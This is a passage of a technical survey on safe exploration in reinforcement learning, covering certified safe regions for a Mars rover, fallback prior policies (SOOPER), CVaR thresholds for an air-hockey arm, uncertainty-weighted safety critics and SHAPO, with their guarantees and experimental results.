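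- Mentee can try things that its mentor never does, and has no general guarantee of safety when it does so.
- Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can also surpass its mentors, but avoids simple events that none of them has caused before.

Cohen and colleagues knew of no agent for general environments with a stronger performance guarantee than matching its mentor, except those that, by their theorem, will be destroyed or incapacitated. They leave open whether a stronger guarantee is possible without that danger. If the foreman has never used the passage because nobody told him it was there, he behaves exactly like a foreman who knows about a pit. A robot that learns only from what he does will take the long way round in both cases.

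## How do practical learners explore within a safety limit?

A robot whose foreman never uses the passage could still find out whether it is safe, provided that the danger gives some warning. If the floor slopes more and more steeply towards the pit, the robot can drive in a little way, measure the slope and turn back in time. Many practical methods depend on this kind of warning. The agent starts from places or policies known to be safe, assumes the worst about harm and the best about reward, and goes further as it gathers evidence.

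### Widening a certified region

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) applies this method to a rover on Mars. The rover leaves Earth without detailed pictures of the ground, so it must learn after landing which slopes are too steep. It starts with a model of how each move changes its position, but not of each spot's steepness or scientific reward. The safety limit applies at every step, so a gentle slope now does not make up for a dangerous one later.

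The method needs a starting area known to be safe and a known limit L on how fast safety can change with distance, like the limit Liaw and Plaut put on reward. For example, suppose the rover must stay off slopes above 25 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. If the slope at the rover's position is at most 15 degrees, every spot within 5 metres is safe. The rover drives to the edge of this circle and finds a slope of at most 19 degrees, so every spot within 3 metres of its new position is also safe.

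In general, a spot s passes the test if some spot s′ that the rover has already certified satisfies

l(s′) − L · (distance between s and s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) is the lowest plausible safety score at s′ and h is the threshold. In the example the score is minus the slope and h is −25. The rover gets l from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for each spot together with a margin of error. Using the highest plausible score instead gives a larger, optimistic region, which contains every spot that may still turn out to be safe.

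A spot can pass this test and still leave the rover stuck. The floor of a crater may be level while every way out is too steep. Wachi and Sui therefore certify a spot only if the rover can reach it in one step from the certified region and can get back there through spots that also pass the test. Moldovan and Abbeel had already proposed in 2012 that agents should restrict exploration to moves they can probably undo. Such a rule would keep the warehouse robot out of the loading pit even if the bottom of the pit were flat. But it depends on how well the agent can predict its own movements. Wachi and Sui assume that every move has exactly the expected result, whereas a rover whose wheels slip might not be able to drive back up.

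The rover next looks for certified spots where a good measurement could enlarge the certified region, and visits the one whose safety is most uncertain. Once it has finished mapping, it chooses among the certified spots by adding to each one's predicted reward a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of that prediction. The bonus leads it to try unfamiliar spots within the region.

Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe spot and eventually earns nearly the best reward possible within the area it can safely learn about from its starting point. If a steep ridge surrounds a rich, perfectly level site, the rover never gets there, and the site's reward is not included in that benchmark.

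Mapping the whole area can also waste a lot of time, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The rover assumes that every spot that might be safe is safe, that spots outside the certified region give their highest plausible reward, and that spots inside give their lowest. If its best plan under these assumptions stays inside the region, more mapping cannot help and the rover stops mapping. A variant that also accounts for how likely each spot is to be safe works better in practice but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

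They tested this in a simulation that used real elevation data for a patch of Mars, divided into 1,200 squares, with randomly generated rewards. A rover that finished mapping first earned 49% as much as one that had complete information from the start. Early stopping raised this to 78%, and the variant to 81%. An older method that only widens the region earned 34%. None of the methods took an unsafe action, so the extra mapping reduced the reward without preventing any harm.

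### A safe policy to fall back on

A map of safe squares is practical for a rover on a grid but not for a racing car, whose state includes its speed, heading and steering. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that starts from a safe policy instead of a safe place. This cautious "prior policy" is trained in a simulator or on recorded data and earns little reward. The agent tries to improve on it without exceeding a safety limit in any training episode.

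Before each action, the agent adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the prior policy's action instead.

Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2, and there is no discounting. A fast turn followed by the prior policy has a predicted cost of 1.5, and the agent adds 2 because its models give different predictions for the turn. The total is 5.5, so the agent follows the prior policy instead. After more driving, the predictions differ less and the agent adds only 1. This brings the total to 4.5, so the agent may make the same turn.

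The extra penalty is the size of the uncertainty multiplied by a weight. In the proof's formula, the weight is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 11 times as large if nothing else changes. A longer horizon makes this agent more cautious because an error about the next state can affect the cost of every later step.

The agent plans its new policy inside its learned model of the world, where crashes do no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the safety check would hand control to the prior policy, and the agent then receives the lowest reward that the prior policy could plausibly earn from that point. This gives the agent a reason to find behavior that beats the prior policy without triggering the check. The planner also adds a bonus for uncertainty, while the safety check penalizes it, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar situations but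 enters them in reality only as far as the safety limit allows.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that regret over N episodes grows at most in proportion to

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the agent can learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. Γ grows with N, and the bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics. Several earlier methods first widened the safe region without regard to reward, so their guarantees covered only the final policy and allowed any amount of lost reward before that.

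The guarantee requires a prior policy that meets the budget under every world-model the agent initially considers plausible. The true dynamics must be among those models, and the agent must know in advance how quickly dynamics, reward and cost can change. Someone must also return the agent to a starting state after each episode. The budget limits only expected cost, so a policy with a 4% chance of a crash that costs 100 units would meet a budget of 5.

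In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies with the wrong physics for five tasks, then let the agents continue learning with the right physics. They recorded the highest cost during training, which is a stricter test than the cost of the finished policy. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks and did at least as well as any other method that stayed within it. The agents used disagreement among a group of neural networks in place of the uncertainty in the theorems, so the proofs don't strictly cover them, although the results agree with the proofs.

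### When a tight limit blocks learning

SOOPER starts with a policy that is already safe. An agent without such a policy has to learn from experience what leads to harm, and a strict safety limit can prevent it from getting that experience.

In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied safe exploration with a simulated robot arm that plays air hockey. The arm has to shoot a puck into a goal without touching the sides of the table or overstraining its joints. The agent knows how its arm moves, but it has to learn which situations lead to violations later. For each situation, it predicts a range of future violations and averages the worst cases to get the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It then corrects its actions to keep this average below a threshold, δ.

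With a low fixed δ, the arm took longer to learn to score and to become safe. It explored too little to find out where violations happen, so its estimates of danger improved slowly, much as the timid mice never tested the longer visits they feared. A high fixed δ removed this problem, but the arm then committed violations more often.

The best compromise was a threshold, δ, that started high and fell during training. After each episode, the program lowers δ if violations exceed a budget and raises it if they stay below it. This resembles updating a Lagrange multiplier, except that it changes the threshold instead of the weight on violations.

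A learner of this type can also forget what it learned about harm as it gets better at avoiding it. It trains on a limited store of recent experience, so as it commits fewer violations, new safe experience pushes the old failures out. The agent may then become too optimistic. Günster and colleagues prevent this by keeping failures in a separate store and including some of them in every round of training.

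Compared with standard methods, their agent committed fewer violations in air hockey but learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. Much of the lost return came from pucks that started near the edge of the table, which the arm could not hit hard without breaking a limit. Agents trained with multipliers hit these pucks anyway. Without these starting positions, their agent's return improved more than that of the agents trained with multipliers.

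A budget that the agent cannot meet has a worse effect, because it can stop the agent from doing its task. In another simulated task, a cart has to travel along a rail while balancing a pole. With cost budgets of 0.1 and 5, δ fell towards zero and the cart stayed where it was with the pole upright. Günster and colleagues used a budget of 40 for their main comparison. An agent with a multiplier was less sensitive to the budget, because a large multiplier penalises violations heavily without forbidding them. A cart that stays still is useless for deliveries, but near a person it is better than one that may exceed the limit.

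### Putting caution where the estimate is weak

Many agents use a safety critic, a neural network that predicts the future harm from each action. An ordinary critic may underestimate dangers that are rare in its training data. A conservative critic corrects for this by raising its estimates, but it can raise them nearly everywhere, even for safe actions. Suppose the true harm is 10 for driving into the pit and 0 for driving on clear floor. If the critic predicts 10 for the pit and 9 for the floor, both look dangerous, and the agent gets little guidance about which way to turn.

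In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) concentrate caution where the critic's estimates are uncertain. Their Uncertain Safety Critic estimates how much a small change to each piece of training data would alter the network. It uses this sensitivity, u, to weight the conservative part of training by log(1 + u), and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above average. Before any doubling, the weight is about 0.1 at u = 0.1 and 2.4 at u = 10. Doubling raises the latter to 4.8.

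To reduce the uncertainty, the method then picks the least certain examples and assigns each a cost based on similar examples, giving closer ones more weight. If one neighbour is 1 metre away and has a cost of 0, and another is 3 metres away and has a cost of 8, the new estimate is 2. Like the limit L, this can fail at the edge of a pit, where a deadly spot may have mostly harmless neighbours. Limiting how far each update can change the critic reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

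In a simulated driving task, the new critic was much better at predicting where costs rise and fall, with an error of 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. The effect on actual harm was smaller. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, but in the task where they specify the baseline, it is an agent with no safety mechanism. That agent's average cost was 9.50 and the new method's was 6.02, still above the limit of 5. The conservative critic had a slightly lower cost, 5.57, but earned less reward.

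Another of their tasks shows why harm during training and harm by the finished policy need separate measurements. In CarButton2, a simulated car must press the right button while avoiding 14 hazards and several wrong buttons. The cost limit is again 5. The last two columns come from ten runs of the finished policy.

| Method | Average cost in training | Average cost of finished policy | Runs that completed the task |
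|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 10.3 | 31.3 | 100% |
| PID multiplier | 3.4 | 0 | 0% |
| Learned penalty in the reward (RCPO) | 4.6 | 101.8 | 30% |
| Limit on each policy update (CPO) | 9.1 | 47.3 | 100% |
| Ordinary safety critic | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Conservative safety critic | 6.5 | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.3 | 13.6 | 100% |

RCPO stayed within the limit on average during training, but its finished policy had 20 times the permitted cost. Two other finished policies did no harm, but they never pressed the button. The Uncertain Safety Critic had the lowest cost of the three methods that always completed the task, but that cost was still nearly three times the limit. Its standard deviation was about as large as its average, and ten runs are few for costs that vary so much. The critic met the limit both during and after training in two of the study's six tasks.

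### Rare but very costly episodes

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) sets two goals for safe exploration. The first is to reduce the total cost of all the policies an agent goes through during training, including the initial one, which is usually random. The second is to avoid policies that occasionally have a very high cost, even if their average cost is low.

SHAPO changes how the agent improves its policy. Normally, a learning program works out which small change to the policy's parameters would most improve the objective, here reward minus λ times cost, and makes that change. SHAPO first finds the worst policy within a small distance of the current one. It then works out which change would most improve that worse policy, and applies the change to the current one. Distance depends on how differently the two policies behave, because a tiny change in a neural network's parameters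 can sometimes change its behaviour a lot.

The agent quickly gives up rare dangerous actions but is slow to adopt rare good ones. Suppose a policy has two actions and takes the dangerous one 1% of the time, so that action has little influence on an ordinary update. If the worse policy takes it 2% of the time, the push to avoid it becomes about twice as strong. If the rare action is a good one instead, the worse policy might take it only 0.5% of the time, which halves the push towards it.

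Mani and colleagues interpret this as pessimism about the policy itself. The agent learns its parameters from limited data, so they could easily have come out somewhat different, and SHAPO is designed to account for the unfavorable differences. In simulated robot tasks, Mani and colleagues report fewer failures throughout training, fewer episodes with extreme costs, and better task performance than with existing methods. Applying the same idea to the safety critic had less effect than applying it to the policy.

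Unlike SOOPER, SHAPO has no fallback policy and does not check actions before the agent takes them. An update can make an action rarer only after that action has appeared in the agent's experience. SHAPO can therefore make a second accident less likely, but it offers little protection against a first accident unlike anything the agent has experienced.

### Learning on physical machines

All the experiments so far in this section took place in simulators, where a crash wastes only computing time. Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled racing car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, taking 60 actions a second. Delays in the motors and in the cameras that tracked its position made the task harder.

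The prior policy came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. It followed a cautious route and earned little reward. The researchers then let the car learn from its own driving and repeated the experiment five times. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than a simulated result because it doesn't depend on the simulator being accurate. But the experiment used one car on one small course, and people could put the car back at the start after each attempt.

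The air-hockey method is further from this stage. Günster and colleagues say that training directly on real robots is still hard, because a robot has to visit unsafe states to learn where its limits are. They suggest training in a realistic simulator and then transferring the policy to the robot. To test how model errors affect the method, they added random disturbances and a friction-like force that was missing from the agent's model. The agent's return fell as the disturbances grew, but its safety stayed about the same. This test was also run in simulation, so it covers only the errors that the experimenters thought to include.

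An agent such as a Mars rover has to learn in a single continuous run, with nobody to reset it. Wendl and colleagues leave this case for future work.
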